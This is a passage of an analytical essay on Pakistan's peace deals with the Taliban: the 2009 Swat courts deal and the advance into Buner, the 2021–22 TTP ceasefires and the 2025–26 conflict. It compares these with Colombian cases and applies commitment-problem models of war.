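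The law was milder than its reputation, since it gave the Taliban no seats on its courts and no power to choose the judges. South Asia Terrorism Portal's *Text of draft Nizam-e-Adl Regulation 2009* (2009) shows that the *qazis*, or Islamic judges, had to be judicial officers whom the state had already appointed. They had to decide civil cases within six months and criminal cases within four. Two appeal courts would sit above them, and the provincial government was to set up more courts when cases piled up.

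A judge in Swat could not easily rule against armed men who controlled the roads. Human Rights Watch warned that an official who defied the Taliban risked being killed. The Taliban had already imposed their own version of Islamic law, whipping people in public, closing girls' schools and barring women from leaving home without a male relative.

The government had conceded which law would apply in the division, but on 19 April Sufi Muhammad told a crowd in Mingora that the government must also withdraw all its judges from there within four days. He said that Islam had no room for democracy and that Pakistan's higher courts were un-Islamic.

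### The move into Buner and Shangla

Dawn's *Swat Taliban move in to gain foothold in Buner* (2009) shows that by 8 April the Taliban had occupied a village, a police post and a school in Buner and set up a base four kilometres from Daggar, the district headquarters. The president had not yet signed the law, so the Taliban could not have entered to enforce it, though they later gave that as their reason. Newsline wrongly places the advance after the signing.

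Local people in Buner resisted at first. Businessman Fateh Khan raised a militia, which joined the police in a fierce battle against the Taliban. Police estimated that 20 militants died, according to Time. The Taliban then brought in more men and weapons from Swat without interruption. Estimates of their strength in the district ranged from 600 to 1,000 fighters, while Buner had fewer than 500 policemen for more than half a million people.

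The government also weakened Buner's defence. US Embassy Islamabad's *Buner Operations Continue with Request for IDP Assistance* (2009), a leaked cable, reports that the local commissioner disbanded the militia in early April so that the Taliban could enter unopposed. He may have hoped to avoid a battle that the militia would lose. But disbanding it left the men who had fought without protection, and Taliban fighters vowed to find and punish them.

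Mediators, including Sufi Muhammad's deputy, a Taliban commander and the senior official of Malakand Division, went to Buner on 7 April. The fighters refused to leave, saying their leaders had ordered them to stay. Elders then let the Taliban preach in Buner's mosques in return for a promise not to threaten residents, and the fighters agreed to leave by 10 April. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani Taliban expand influence beyond Swat* reported that more than 100 had gone three days later. Others stayed, took over the homes of people who had fled and seized their weapons.

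The Taliban also recruited through preaching, urging young men in the mosques to train to fight Western forces. The Washington Times (2009) described commanders leading prayers and enlisting fighters while armed men patrolled the roads. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Swat Conflict* reports a similar drive in Swat and Shangla, where the Taliban wanted self-sustaining local branches. Nobody seems to have published a count of the recruits, so the evidence shows an effort to rearm but not how many men joined. The Taliban also taxed a marble trader in Buner, closed the shrine of a Sufi saint and banned women from the shops.

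Shangla reportedly fell on 22 April. By then Muslim Khan was saying the Taliban were not bound by the peace accord because they had never signed it. He also said Osama bin Laden would be welcome in Swat. On 24 April Sufi Muhammad's spokesman announced that outside fighters would leave Buner. Some did, but local Taliban stayed, and scores of armed men still moved freely around the district.

### The offensive

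The army attacked in Lower Dir, west of Swat, in the last days of April. On 28 April it bombed Taliban positions in Buner, and troops took Daggar the next morning. Pakistani forces are thought to have killed about 50 militants in Lower Dir and a similar number in Buner, but these figures are uncertain. When Sufi Muhammad's son died on 7 May, the army counted him among ten dead militants, while the TNSM said helicopter fire had killed him.

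The province still tried to save the deal by setting up the appeal court that Sufi Muhammad had demanded, but the TNSM rejected the court on 3 May because the government had not consulted the group. Dawn reported that on 4 May the Taliban took control of Mingora and besieged a building housing 46 security personnel.

The Taliban entered Buner about four weeks before they seized Mingora. Khattak's review reverses this order, but its footnotes cite an April report for Buner and a May report for Mingora, which agree with Dawn's dates. The order affects the likely explanation for Mingora's fall. The Taliban moved into Buner during a truce, while the army was holding back. They seized Mingora six days after the army attacked them in Buner, so the seizure was probably at least partly a response to the offensive.

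On 5 May the provincial government expected half a million people to flee, according to KPBS's *Pakistan expects 500,000 to flee Taliban fighting* (2009). More than 100,000 had already left Buner and Lower Dir. About two million people across the region eventually fled. Before attacking Mingora, the army told the town's more than 300,000 residents to leave, and most did. Dawn's *Mingora exudes air of death* (2009) reported that about 50,000 stayed, without running water, electricity or a working hospital. One resident said that most of the Taliban had fled when the troops arrived, leaving a few to fight in the streets.

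Civilians who stayed were in danger from both sides. Hidayatullah, a Mingora resident who spoke to New Hampshire Public Radio (2009), stayed because his neighbourhood was not on the army's list of areas likely to see fighting. Machine-gun bullets hit his house, and soldiers shot at him in the street. He confirmed that the Taliban had beheaded people and hung their bodies from trees and lampposts.

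### Whether the deal turned Pakistanis against the Taliban

Officials defended the deal as an answer to a genuine grievance. Hoti said in February that people who had fought for Islamic courts now had no motive to continue. If the lack of these courts was the main reason for the insurgency, creating them should have weakened it. Instead, the Taliban took another district and Sufi Muhammad rejected the judges. The deal did not satisfy the leaders, though it may have satisfied some residents and lower-ranking supporters.

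Another defence was that the deal exposed the Taliban's aims and won public support for a military campaign. Fair and Jones (2009) note in *Pakistan's War Within* that before 2009 many Pakistanis had been wary of army operations against their fellow citizens, and that some believed the government was acting on Washington's orders. The mood changed quickly in April 2009. On 13 April no member of the National Assembly voted against the courts law. On 22 April Fazlur Rehman, the leader of a religious party, warned the assembly that the Taliban were closing in on Islamabad and said the Swat deal was "based on defeat". By the end of the month, residents of the capital were discussing whether to leave.

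In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Pakistanis with an unfavourable view of the Taliban rose from 33 per cent in the spring of 2008 to 70 per cent a year later. The second survey took place during the offensive, so it cannot show how much of the change came from the failed deal. In April 2009 television channels had also broadcast a video of Taliban men flogging a screaming woman in Swat, which caused outrage across the country. But the deal probably contributed, because the government had given the Taliban what they said they wanted, which made it harder to argue that the army was fighting only for the Americans.

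There is little sign that officials made the deal to expose the Taliban, though exposing them became a useful argument once the deal was failing. When the Taliban were already in Buner, an ANP leader told the Christian Science Monitor that the militants had seen they could work within the government's law. As troops moved towards Buner, a close aide to Zardari was still asking for the deal to be given a chance. By 29 April the US embassy expected the province to keep "going through the motions" on the courts to show that it had kept its side of the bargain. The people of Buner, who had opposed the Taliban from the start and did not need convincing, suffered much of the harm.

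### Whether the Taliban could have spread without a truce

The Taliban had won most of Swat by fighting rather than through a truce, and in 2007, before either of these deals, they also overran Shangla. The February 2009 agreement mostly recognised control that the army had failed to break in three rounds of fighting.

Buner is a stronger case against the truce. In 2008 villagers there drove the Taliban back, although a suicide bomber later killed more than 30 people in revenge. The Jamestown Foundation found that the government and local people had together stopped the Taliban's attempts to enter neighbouring districts in 2007 and 2008. That fits Buner but overstates their success in Shangla, at least for a time. In April 2009 local people in Buner resisted again, but the authorities sent mediators and disbanded the villagers' militia while Taliban reinforcements arrived from Swat.

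The truce therefore probably made the Taliban's advance into Buner much faster and easier. They might have tried anyway, since they had the men and had wanted revenge on the district since 2008. The government could have defended Buner without breaking the February declaration, which did not allow the Taliban to enter other districts, and Hoti had said that troops would respond to attacks. Officials chose to hold back even when the Taliban invaded, perhaps because they feared losing the only agreement they had.

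The army, which had failed for more than a year, retook Swat's main towns within weeks. The Taliban had not weakened during the truce, so the army more likely succeeded because it now had public and political support for a larger campaign and was prepared to empty whole towns. This is the best argument that the deal helped the state, although the state might have changed course without it.

### What remained afterwards

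The government kept the Islamic courts. AsiaNews' *Sharia is still the law of reference in the districts* reported that many residents had expected it to review the law after the offensive and the arrest of Sufi Muhammad in July, but the state approved more judges instead. The law was still in force in 2025, when the Provincial Assembly of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa's *Khyber Pakhtunkhwa Shariah Nizam-e-Adl Regulation (Amendment) Act, 2025* let the government extend the terms of the judges' assistants. The courts' survival supports the officials' view that the demand for them was separate from the insurgency. But the courts did not solve the wider problem of justice in Swat. Fleischner, writing for the Washington research centre CSIS, found that the military was illegally holding 2,500 terrorism suspects there.

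The army's offensive took Fazlullah's territory and killed or captured many of his commanders, but he escaped to Afghanistan and was able to rebuild there. By 2012 he was repeatedly attacking Pakistan from Kunar province, according to Khattak. He became leader of the whole TTP in 2013, and an American drone strike killed him in Afghanistan in 2018. Taliban fighters returned to Swat in 2022 during another truce.

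## Pakistan's truce with the Taliban in 2021–2022

The 2014 offensive had driven most of the TTP into Afghanistan, so its commanders no longer held a valley or district when Pakistan next negotiated with them. Pakistan agreed to a truce, freed prisoners and discussed letting fighters come home, but it never set aside an area for them. If the TTP still grew stronger, it did not need a formal enclave in Pakistan to do so. The case is an imperfect test of this, because the group already had a refuge in Afghanistan and some of its men returned to Pakistan during the talks.

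### Two ceasefires

The Afghan Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, and Pakistan soon asked them to arrange talks with the TTP. Lieutenant General Faiz Hameed, a former intelligence chief who commanded the army in Peshawar, led the Pakistani side, and Sirajuddin Haqqani, the Afghan interior minister, hosted. Yousafzai writes that the TTP wanted a neutral venue and chose Kabul. Pakistan accepted partly because a meeting there would prove that the group's leaders lived in Afghanistan, which the Afghan Taliban denied.

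Some Pakistanis thought the Afghan Taliban's role as host would make this deal different from earlier ones. Ismail Khan, a senior journalist, told The News International that the Afghan Taliban could guarantee an agreement because the TTP lived under their protection. The elders who vouched for earlier deals had no such power. But *Understanding Tehrik-e-Taliban Pakistan's Unrelenting Posture* (Sayed and Jadoon, 2022) calls the Afghan Taliban a "reluctant facilitator". The TTP had fought beside them for years, and if they pushed TTP fighters too hard, some might join the regional branch of Islamic State, the Afghan Taliban's main rival.

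The first ceasefire began on 9 November 2021 and lasted a month. Pakistan released up to 100 low-level prisoners, according to The Express Tribune's *Dozens of TTP members freed as truce holds* (2021). The TTP then resumed fighting and claimed 45 attacks in December, its highest monthly total for several years. In April 2022 it claimed 54.

That month Pakistan bombed targets in eastern Afghanistan. USIP, a research institute funded by the US Congress, thought this pressure, and perhaps threats to restrict border trade, had persuaded some Afghan Taliban leaders to push the TTP back into talks. The TTP declared a short truce for the Eid holiday in May, extended it twice, and in early June made it indefinite. The Express Tribune reported that the Pakistani delegates had asked for three months to consult people at home, which may be why some accounts describe a three-month truce.

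The TTP claimed no attacks from mid-May until September, so its leaders evidently could restrain most of their men when they wanted to. Other groups kept fighting. PIPS, a research institute in Islamabad, linked Hafiz Gul Bahadur's faction to six attacks in the first weeks of the truce. Before 2014, Bahadur had kept peace with Pakistan while the TTP attacked it. His group wanted the government to negotiate with it as well.

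### What Pakistan conceded and refused

Pakistan amended its constitution in 2018 to merge the tribal areas into Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. The TTP's main demand was to reverse the merger, and it also wanted the army to leave. Meeting both demands would have given the TTP a strong position in an area of about 27,000 km², nearly two-thirds the size of the Caguán zone, with no date for giving the area back.

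| Subject | What the TTP wanted | Pakistan's position |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners | Release of 102 commanders and fighters | Freed most of them |
| Islamic law | Sharia rules in Malakand and the former tribal areas | Apparently willing |
| The army | Withdrawal from the former tribal areas | Open to a reduction |
| The 2018 merger | Reversal | Refused |
| The TTP itself | To keep its weapons and organisation | Wanted it to disarm and dissolve |

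RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reported that Pakistan freed most of the 102 but was reluctant to release two commanders from Swat. One was Muslim Khan, Fazlullah's spokesman in 2009. According to reports cited in The Friday Times' *Negotiations between government and TTP continue despite slim chances of success*, Pakistan later pardoned both men and handed them to the Afghan Taliban, who would pass them on to the TTP only if the talks succeeded. If those reports are right, this was one of the better-designed concessions in Pakistan's deals, although Pakistan had to trust the Afghan Taliban to hold the men.

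Sources disagree on whether the government agreed to withdraw troops. Khattak, in *'Clouds Of War Are Gathering'*, cites Pakistani media reports that it had agreed to withdraw a large share of its soldiers from the north-west. But PIPS listed withdrawal among the demands blocking the talks. Most likely the negotiators offered a reduction as part of a settlement the two sides never reached.

The terms on weapons are less clear. In June 2022 Pakistan flew a jirga, a council of elders and politicians, to Kabul. Two of its members later told Yousafzai that under the terms announced there, all TTP members could go home within three months, keep their weapons and escape prosecution for past crimes. Nobody wrote the agreement down. One delegate recalled Hameed saying beforehand that he had already concluded the talks and needed the jirga to give the deal public ownership.

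Yet the army assured Pakistan's political leaders that month that it would make no deal outside the constitution. In August, *Taliban-brokered TTP talks end in deadlock* (Yousuf, 2022) reported that the two sides still disagreed about disarmament and the merger. The delegates may have heard an offer that Hameed had no authority to make. As at Shakai in 2004, the lack of a written text let each side describe a different deal.

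The TTP also had reasons to distrust Pakistan. USIP says one camp in the group expected the army to turn on members once they had disarmed, as they believed it had done after earlier deals. A promise of amnesty could not solve this commitment problem.

### The fighters who came home

In the summer of 2022, armed TTP members reappeared in Swat, Dir, Bajaur and Buner. Zahid writes in *The Pakistani Taliban's Re-Emergence in Swat* that Pakistan had reportedly allowed local members to visit their families during the talks. The army said instead that a "small number of armed men" had sneaked in from Afghanistan and were staying on mountain tops between Swat and Dir, and it called reports of a large presence "grossly exaggerated". Yousafzai writes that the government brought fighters back without disarming or registering them, which would have left it with little way of knowing how many there were.

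Politicians have since given much larger numbers. Aaj News' *PTI govt was trying to ‘resettle’ TTP in Pakistan* (2022) reported that former prime minister Imran Khan, whom parliament had removed in April 2022, said his government had planned to resettle about 40,000 people, including five to ten thousand fighters and their families. He later said the plan had stalled because the provinces would not cooperate, according to Dawn's *Imran planned to settle TTP fighters in ex-Fata*. Nukta's *Court rejects TTP resettlement probe* reported that foreign minister Ishaq Dar claimed 35,000 to 40,000 militants had actually returned. Dar seems to have applied Khan's figure for everyone in the plan to fighters alone. The United Nations estimated in 2022 that the TTP had only 3,000 to 4,000 fighters in Afghanistan, so Khattak's figure of hundreds of returned fighters is much more plausible.

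A few hundred militants were enough to frighten people. In August, militants in Matta, in Swat, held members of the security forces hostage for 12 hours. Others abducted seven employees of a mobile phone company and demanded at least 10 million rupees. The TTP claimed responsibility for a bomb that killed two policemen and a member of a local peace committee. Dawn's *TTP used peace talks to swell its ranks* describes a report by Pakistan's counter-terrorism authority that includes these incidents.

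On 10 October gunmen fired on a school van in Swat and killed the driver. Arab News' *Thousands protest, demand restoration of peace in Swat Valley* (2022) reported that the TTP denied involvement, but that thousands of people protested in Mingora the next day. The driver's family and other protesters kept up a sit-in for more than 40 hours before burying him. Dawn's *KP protests denounce resurgence of violence* (2022) reported rallies in two other districts and said a government spokesperson blamed splinter groups opposed to the talks.

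The protesters were angry with the army as well as the Taliban. Idris Ali Shah, a Swat resident, complained that officials had called the Taliban ruthless terrorists and were now negotiating with them without consulting local people (Khan 2022, *Why Swat locals are angry with both military and the Taliban*). A provincial lawmaker from the ruling party said he had toured the whole valley and seen neither militants nor any anger at the government, which is hard to believe given the size of the rallies.

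In 2009 the state had conceded much of Swat before the public turned against the deal. This time residents protested while the militants were still few, and by December the counter-terrorism authority said security operations had dispersed them. By returning, the TTP gained a foothold from which it could kidnap and extort, but it did not regain control of the valley.

### The end of the ceasefire

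The talks were already failing when the protests began. In July Pakistan sent a delegation led by Taqi Usmani, a religious scholar whom both Taliban movements revere, but he could not persuade the TTP to soften its demands, according to Terrorism Monitor's *The Impact of Ayman Zawahiri's Killing on Pakistan-TTP Reconciliation Talks*. On 31 July an American drone killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in Kabul, and the TTP accused Pakistan of helping. A week later unknown attackers in Afghanistan killed Umar Khalid Khurasani, a senior TTP commander and negotiator.

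The TTP resumed its attacks in September but did not formally end the ceasefire until 28 November. It said the army had attacked its men without pause in Lakki Marwat, a district south of Peshawar, according to SATP's *TTP ends ceasefire with government, orders its militants to carry out attacks*. The announcement changed little. The TTP claimed 59 attacks in November, and the truce was officially in force for all but the last few days of that month.

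### Attacks before, during and after the talks

The yearly totals come from PIPS's *Pakistan Security Report 2025* and earlier editions, and cover the whole country and all armed groups. The figures for 2022 and 2023 are calculated from the percentage changes.

| Year | Attacks | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 146 | −36% |
| 2021 | 207 | +42% |
| 2022 | about 262 | +27% |
| 2023 | about 306 | +17% |
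| 2024 | 521 | +70% |
| 2025 | 699 | +34% |

Attacks were already rising quickly before the first ceasefire began in November 2021. They rose fastest in 2024, more than a year after the talks had ended. Fighters who came home in 2022 may have needed time to rebuild their networks, but after such a long delay, the increase could have many other causes. The totals also include attacks by separatists in Balochistan, who had no part in the truce. In 2025, 413 of the 699 attacks took place in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, Business Recorder reported.

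The TTP's own claims follow its behaviour more closely. It claimed an average of 14.5 attacks a month in 2020, 23.5 a month in 2021, and about 46 a month in the eight months of 2022 when it claimed any. It probably inflates these figures or counts minor incidents, since its total of 367 for 2022 is well above the PIPS count for all groups in the country combined. But unless it began exaggerating much more, the rate of its attacks roughly doubled within a year.

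A rough comparison of the two ceasefires suggests that access to Pakistani territory was not the main cause of the violence. The larger increase in claimed attacks followed the first ceasefire, which was short and came before the reported return to Swat. The TTP claimed 45 attacks in the month after it ended, almost double its 2021 monthly average. Some fighters came home during the second ceasefire, and claimed attacks rose from 54 in the month before it to 59 in November and 69 in December. I would not put much weight on the exact sizes of these increases, because the group may have postponed some of the December 2021 attacks. The return to Swat seems to better explain where the TTP appeared than how often it attacked.

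### What the Afghan Taliban's victory gave the TTP

The fall of Kabul could account for most of this growth. The Afghan Taliban freed hundreds of TTP members from Afghan prisons, including Faqir Muhammad, a senior commander from Bajaur. Pakistan, by contrast, released about 100 low-level men in its first exchange. TTP fighters who had been helping the Afghan insurgency could now fight in Pakistan, and the group's leaders no longer had to fear the American drones that had killed several of their predecessors in Afghanistan.

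The TTP acquired American rifles and thermal sights from the collapsed Afghan army. In March 2022 three attackers used sniper rifles with such sights against a military fort in Tank, near South Waziristan. Sayed and Jadoon report that all three were Afghans.

According to MEMRI's *Looking Ahead 2024*, UN monitors concluded in May 2022 that of all the foreign extremist groups in Afghanistan, the TTP had "arguably benefitted the most" from the Taliban takeover. The group had begun to recover earlier, after 2018 by Sayed and Jadoon's account. Eight militant groups joined it in 2020, when the Afghan Taliban had signed a withdrawal agreement with the United States but had not yet won.

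Pakistan's counter-terrorism authority gave more weight to the talks. It told the Senate in December 2022 that the TTP had "gained considerable ground" during them, though it acknowledged that the American withdrawal had also helped. The authority answered to Imran Khan's successors in government, who were glad to blame him even though the talks had continued for months after he left office. Its claim is still partly right. Khattak reports that the TTP recruited scores of boys and men in the north-west in the weeks around the end of the truce, among them a 17-year-old who sent his family a farewell message from Afghanistan. Recruiting them would have been easier for recruiters who already lived nearby.

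The talks probably helped the TTP slightly, by returning prisoners and letting some fighters re-enter districts it had lost. But its most valuable protected territory was in Afghanistan, and Pakistan could not take that away by ending a truce. The case is therefore weaker evidence about the effects of ceding territory in general than it first seems.

### Local talks and a wider war, 2025–2026

By October 2025 Khyber Pakhtunkhwa's police chief put the number of fighters active in the province at about 8,000, according to Yousafzai. In Bajaur that August, a jirga of elders had asked TTP commanders to return to Afghanistan or at least move their fighting away from the villages, without offering them land or authority. The commanders refused, the army resumed its operation, and tens of thousands of people fled.

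Tirah, a remote valley in the Khyber district, shows how a group can gain something like an enclave without being granted one. Defence minister Khawaja Asif said in Arab News' *Pakistan rules out military operation in northwestern Tirah Valley* that 400 to 500 TTP members lived there with their families and profited from hemp grown on more than 12,000 acres. He denied that the army was planning an offensive and blamed the provincial government, run by Imran Khan's party, for building no schools, hospitals or police stations. Asif had an interest in blaming a rival party, but he was also in effect admitting that the state had largely left the valley to others.

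Military force has not stopped the rise in attacks either. Pakistani forces killed a record 1,313 militants in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024, but attacks rose by a third, according to PIPS's *Pakistan witnessed 34 per cent increase in terrorism in 2025*.

Pakistan increasingly fought the TTP's hosts, the Afghan Taliban. After deadly border clashes in October 2025, Qatar and Turkey brokered a ceasefire on 19 October in which both sides promised not to support attacks across the border. Afghanistan International's *No Attacks Reported In Pakistan Since Taliban Ceasefire Takes Effect* (2025) found almost no militant violence in Pakistan over the next three days, apart from one killing in Quetta that the TTP claimed, but three days is too short to judge a truce. According to *Security situation*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), cross-border attacks also fell by 9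 per cent in November and nearly 17 per cent in December, but CRSS linked this to Pakistan's closure of the border.

In late February 2026 Pakistan and Afghanistan began what observers called an "open war", with Pakistani air and ground strikes inside Afghanistan. The Afghan authorities said that one air strike in March killed more than 400 people at a drug rehabilitation centre in Kabul. A temporary ceasefire followed in mid-March, but both sides were still exchanging fire at the end of the month. The Russian state outlet Sputnik Afghanistan reported in *نگاهی بر مذاکرات صلح امارت اسلامی و پاکستان برای کاهش تنش‌ها* (2026) that talks in four countries had produced no tangible result by August.

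Almost three months of calm ended in September, when a bomb at a police mosque in Kohat killed at least 23 people. On 24 September Pakistan announced strikes on ten places in Afghanistan, which the Afghan Taliban said killed four civilians. The Friday Times' *Ceasefires Without Keepers* (2026) points out that Pakistan was still using the operation name it had chosen in February, suggesting that it had never considered the war over.

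The fighting inside Pakistan continued into November. The army reported killing 24 militants, two of them Afghans, in North Waziristan and Balochistan (Rahmati, 2026, *Pakistan Kills 24 Militants, Including Two Afghans, in Operations*). By then Khyber Pakhtunkhwa was under governor's rule, in which an official appointed by the president replaces the elected provincial government. *Terrorists on the run as security forces gain ground following Governor’s Rule* (Dispatch News Desk, 2026) credited the change with helping the army, but this is weak evidence because the outlet is sympathetic and made the judgment so early. On 23 November, *Taliban feel weight of Pakistan's pressure* (Yousaf, 2026) reported that the Afghan government was likely to take steps to address Pakistan's concerns.

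## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The first table compares what each government granted, and the second compares what each group then did.

| Case | Group's earlier hold on the area | Area | Ceasefire | Verification | State forces | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian guerrilla camps, 1989–94 | Unclear | Camps for 150 to 2,000 fighters | Unilateral, where known | Mostly by the state | Close by | Flexible |
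| Caguán zone, 1998–2002 | Strong in the countryside | 42,000 km² | None | FARC refused it | Withdrew | 90 days, extended 11 times |
| Ralito, from 2004 | Unclear | 368 km² | Unilateral, nationwide | OAS | Guarded the group | Six months, later extended |
| FARC disarmament zones, 2017 | Unclear | 26 small sites | Bilateral | UN | Outside a 1 km strip | Ran late |
| Putumayo camp, 2026 | Strong nearby | One camp | Unilateral promise | OAS and both sides | Stayed in the region | Early closure, then a delay |
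| Shakai, 2004 | Strong | No boundary | Verbal | None | Stayed | None for the truce |
| Sararogha, 2005 | Strong | No boundary | Written promise by the group | None; elders gave surety | Stayed | None |
| North Waziristan, 2006–07 | Strong | No boundary | Bilateral | Local committee | Returned to forts | None |
| Gul Bahadur, until about 2014 | Strong | No boundary | Unwritten, mutual | None | Left him alone | None |
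| Swat, May 2008 | Contested | Swat | Written | Committee of both sides | To leave gradually | None |
| Swat, February 2009 | Over 80% of Swat | Swat | Declared by both sides | None | Stayed, but held back | None |
| TTP truce, 2021–22 | Weak since 2014 | None | Temporary, then indefinite | None | Stayed | One month, later none |

| Case | Purpose | Restraint | Rearmament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian guerrilla camps | Disarmament | Groups disarmed | None reported |
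| Caguán zone | Talks | Attacks continued elsewhere | Training and fixed camps; effect on numbers uncertain |
| Ralito | Talks, checking a ceasefire | Killings continued | Unclear; new groups formed later |
| FARC disarmament zones | Disarmament | Most fighters disarmed | None in the zones; some commanders later returned to war |
| Putumayo camp | Disarmament | 99 disarmed, about 1,800 did not | None in the camp |
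| Shakai | End fighting, register foreigners | Collapsed within two months | No figures |
| Sararogha | Contain the fighting | Clashes soon increased | Leader later founded the TTP |
| North Waziristan | End fighting on both sides of the border | Some in Pakistan, none visible in Afghanistan | Al-Qaeda kept a refuge; no count of fighters |
| Gul Bahadur | Mutual non-aggression | Towards Pakistan only | No figures |
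| Swat, May 2008 | Peace, Islamic law | About a month | Residents reported regrouping |
| Swat, February 2009 | Islamic courts | Some in Swat, then an advance into Buner | Recruitment, but no count |
| TTP truce | Talks | No claimed attacks for about four months | Growth, mainly from the Afghan Taliban's victory |

The evidence on rearmament is the weakest. There are no reliable counts of fighters before and after the Caguán zone or any of the Pakistani truces, so it is much clearer what the groups did with their freedom than how much stronger it made them.

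In every case where most of a group gave up its weapons, except that of the small Francisco Garnica Front, the parties had agreed to aim for disarmament before the fighters gathered. No group disarmed when a government granted it territory solely to stop the fighting.

Deadlines alone had little effect because both governments kept extending them, but the FARC made concessions when Pastrana seemed ready to let the zone expire.

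### The commitment problem

War destroys lives and property, so two sides that can foresee its result should usually be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting would. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) argues that one reason states fight anyway is that a side that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that the same mechanism explains several kinds of war, including some long civil wars.

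Suppose a government and an armed group dispute a prize worth 1, such as control of a region. The group has a 0.3 chance of winning a war now, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. If they fight, the government can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and the group 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The war wastes the remaining 0.2, so both would prefer a settlement that gave the group 0.3 and the government 0.7.

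Suppose a sheltered truce would raise the group's chance of winning to 0.6. After the truce, the group could expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war, so the government would have to offer it at least 0.5 and could keep at most 0.5. The government would do better by fighting now, when it can expect 0.6. The group could promise to settle for 0.3 later, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it was stronger.

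The government would still accept the truce if it valued the truce itself at more than 0.1. A truce might let it get prisoners back, hold an election in peace or free its army to fight elsewhere, as Pakistan did by leaving Gul Bahadur alone.

The same arithmetic gives a general rule. Let p be the group's chance of winning now and q its chance after the truce, and let c and k be the losses that war would impose on the government and the group. Fighting now gives the government 1 − p − c, and waiting gives it 1 − (q − k). It therefore prefers to fight now when the shift in power, q − p, is greater than the combined losses from war, c + k. In the example, the shift is 0.3 and the combined losses are 0.2.

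| | Truce strengthens the group a lot | Truce strengthens it less | State arms too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's chance of winning after the truce | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Least the group will accept then | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| What the government keeps | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| What the government gets by fighting now | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Government's better choice | Fight now | Truce | Truce |

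In the last column, the truce helps the group as much as in the first, but the government's own preparations reduce the group's chance from 0.6 to 0.4. If the state arms quickly enough, the group may prefer to fight now. For example, if the group expected its chance to fall to 0.05, the government could later expect 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 from war and would leave the group only 0.15, so the group would rather fight now for 0.2. The balance of forces in Colombia moved sharply towards the state after 2000, so in hindsight the FARC had more reason than the state to worry about delay.

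The rule concerns how much a grant of territory adds to a group's power. A group that already dominates an area, as the FARC did in much of the Caguán, may gain little from formal permission to stay there. By the same reasoning, a weak government army does not by itself make a truce acceptable, because the army may be even weaker when the truce ends.

How much a government cares about the future also matters. In Powell's model, the two sides divide a benefit in every period, and war permanently destroys part of it. Suppose war destroys a fifth, and the group's chances of winning are again 0.3 now and 0.6 later. Fighting now gives the government 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 in every period. If it waits, it can at best keep the whole benefit, worth 1, in the first period. After that, the group could get 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 by fighting, so the government would keep 0.52. Fighting now is better only if the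 government values each period at more than about 92 per cent of the one before. A president with a few years left in office may well value the future less than that. Pastrana's successor would have faced most of the danger from a stronger FARC, though there is no sign that Pastrana reasoned this way.

### Land, hidden arms and learning

Ceding land is also difficult because land can make a group stronger. In Fearon's later work, as Powell explains it, the two sides never fight if each small piece of land shifts the balance of power only slightly. One side demands piece after piece, and the other gives way each time because it finds this no worse than war. But they may fight over a single piece that would cause a sudden jump in power, as a mountain pass might.

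A government that concedes land gradually can therefore avoid a war and still lose a great deal. Pakistan in 2009 partly fits this pattern. It tolerated the Taliban's control of Swat and then their entry into Buner, and attacked only after they had advanced further. But public opinion had also turned against the Taliban by then, so Buner's military value may not be why Pakistan attacked when it did.

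The commitment problem also depends on how well each side can observe the other. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains an argument by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. If a government could see a rival arming before the weapons were ready, it could threaten to attack in time, and the rival would have no reason to arm. War therefore requires some uncertainty about whether power is about to shift. On this argument, verification matters because it gives a government time to respond.

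Information is useful only if the government will act on it. Inspectors in the Caguán could have found out much more about hostages and recruits, but Pastrana was reluctant to close the zone even over what he already knew.

Learning more about an opponent can make war more likely. Many theories attribute war to uncertainty, which suggests that opponents should settle once they understand each other. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer that no concession it could accept would satisfy Hitler. Granting Islamic courts in Swat similarly helped to show that the dispute there was about who would rule.

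### What studies of many truces have found

The model assumes that shelter makes a group more likely to win. *Rebel Organizations in Crackdown and Truce* (Hanson 2019) gives the best cross-national evidence for doubting this. Its worldwide data on how civil conflicts have ended since 1946 includes more than 30 that ended after 1989 in a long truce, with both sides still armed and no major concessions. After such a truce, rebel groups were more likely to split, perform badly in clashes with the government and abuse civilians.

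The 1997 ceasefire in Nagaland explicitly let the rebels carry arms, keep bases and train recruits. Two decades later, the main factions had about 10,000 combat troops between them, more than in the 1990s. Fighting killed more than 500 people between 1991 and 1997, but there were only a handful of deadly clashes in the next twenty years. The rebels rearmed if measured by their number of fighters, but their discipline declined, so their chance of winning may have fallen.

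Hanson found some of the same effects in Sri Lanka, where the Tamil Tigers were much better organised and the truce lasted less than five years. But his results may not apply to the FARC, which wanted to govern Colombia. In an interview about his later book, *Understanding South Asia's "Ordinary Rebels"* (2025), he said that governments tolerate rebels in this way essentially only in separatist conflicts, and are unwilling to do so when a group wants to overthrow the government and could win a national following. Gul Bahadur, whose main war was in another country, is closer to the kind of rebel that Hanson studied.

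Other large studies measure violence more directly than they measure rearmament. *Bayesian Hidden Markov Models for Latent Variable Labeling Assignments in Conflict Research* (Williams, Hermansen and colleagues, 2021) analyses weekly battle deaths in 170 countries from 1989 to 2018. Its statistical model classifies each week as having no violence, stable violence or intensified violence, and estimates how a ceasefire changes the chance of moving between these conditions.

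In the first five weeks of a ceasefire, a country with stable violence was about 3.5 times as likely to move to no violence in any given week. The estimates imply that the weekly chance rose from just under 1 per cent to about 3 per cent, or from roughly 4 to 14 per cent over the five weeks. Ceasefires also made a move from stable to intensified violence about 1.7 times as likely, though this remained less likely than a move to no violence.

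The study excluded local ceasefires, so its findings apply only imperfectly to enclaves. It also combined all of a country's conflicts, so a truce with one group could look like a failure because another group kept fighting. Williams and colleagues list rearming among the reasons for a ceasefire but do not measure it.

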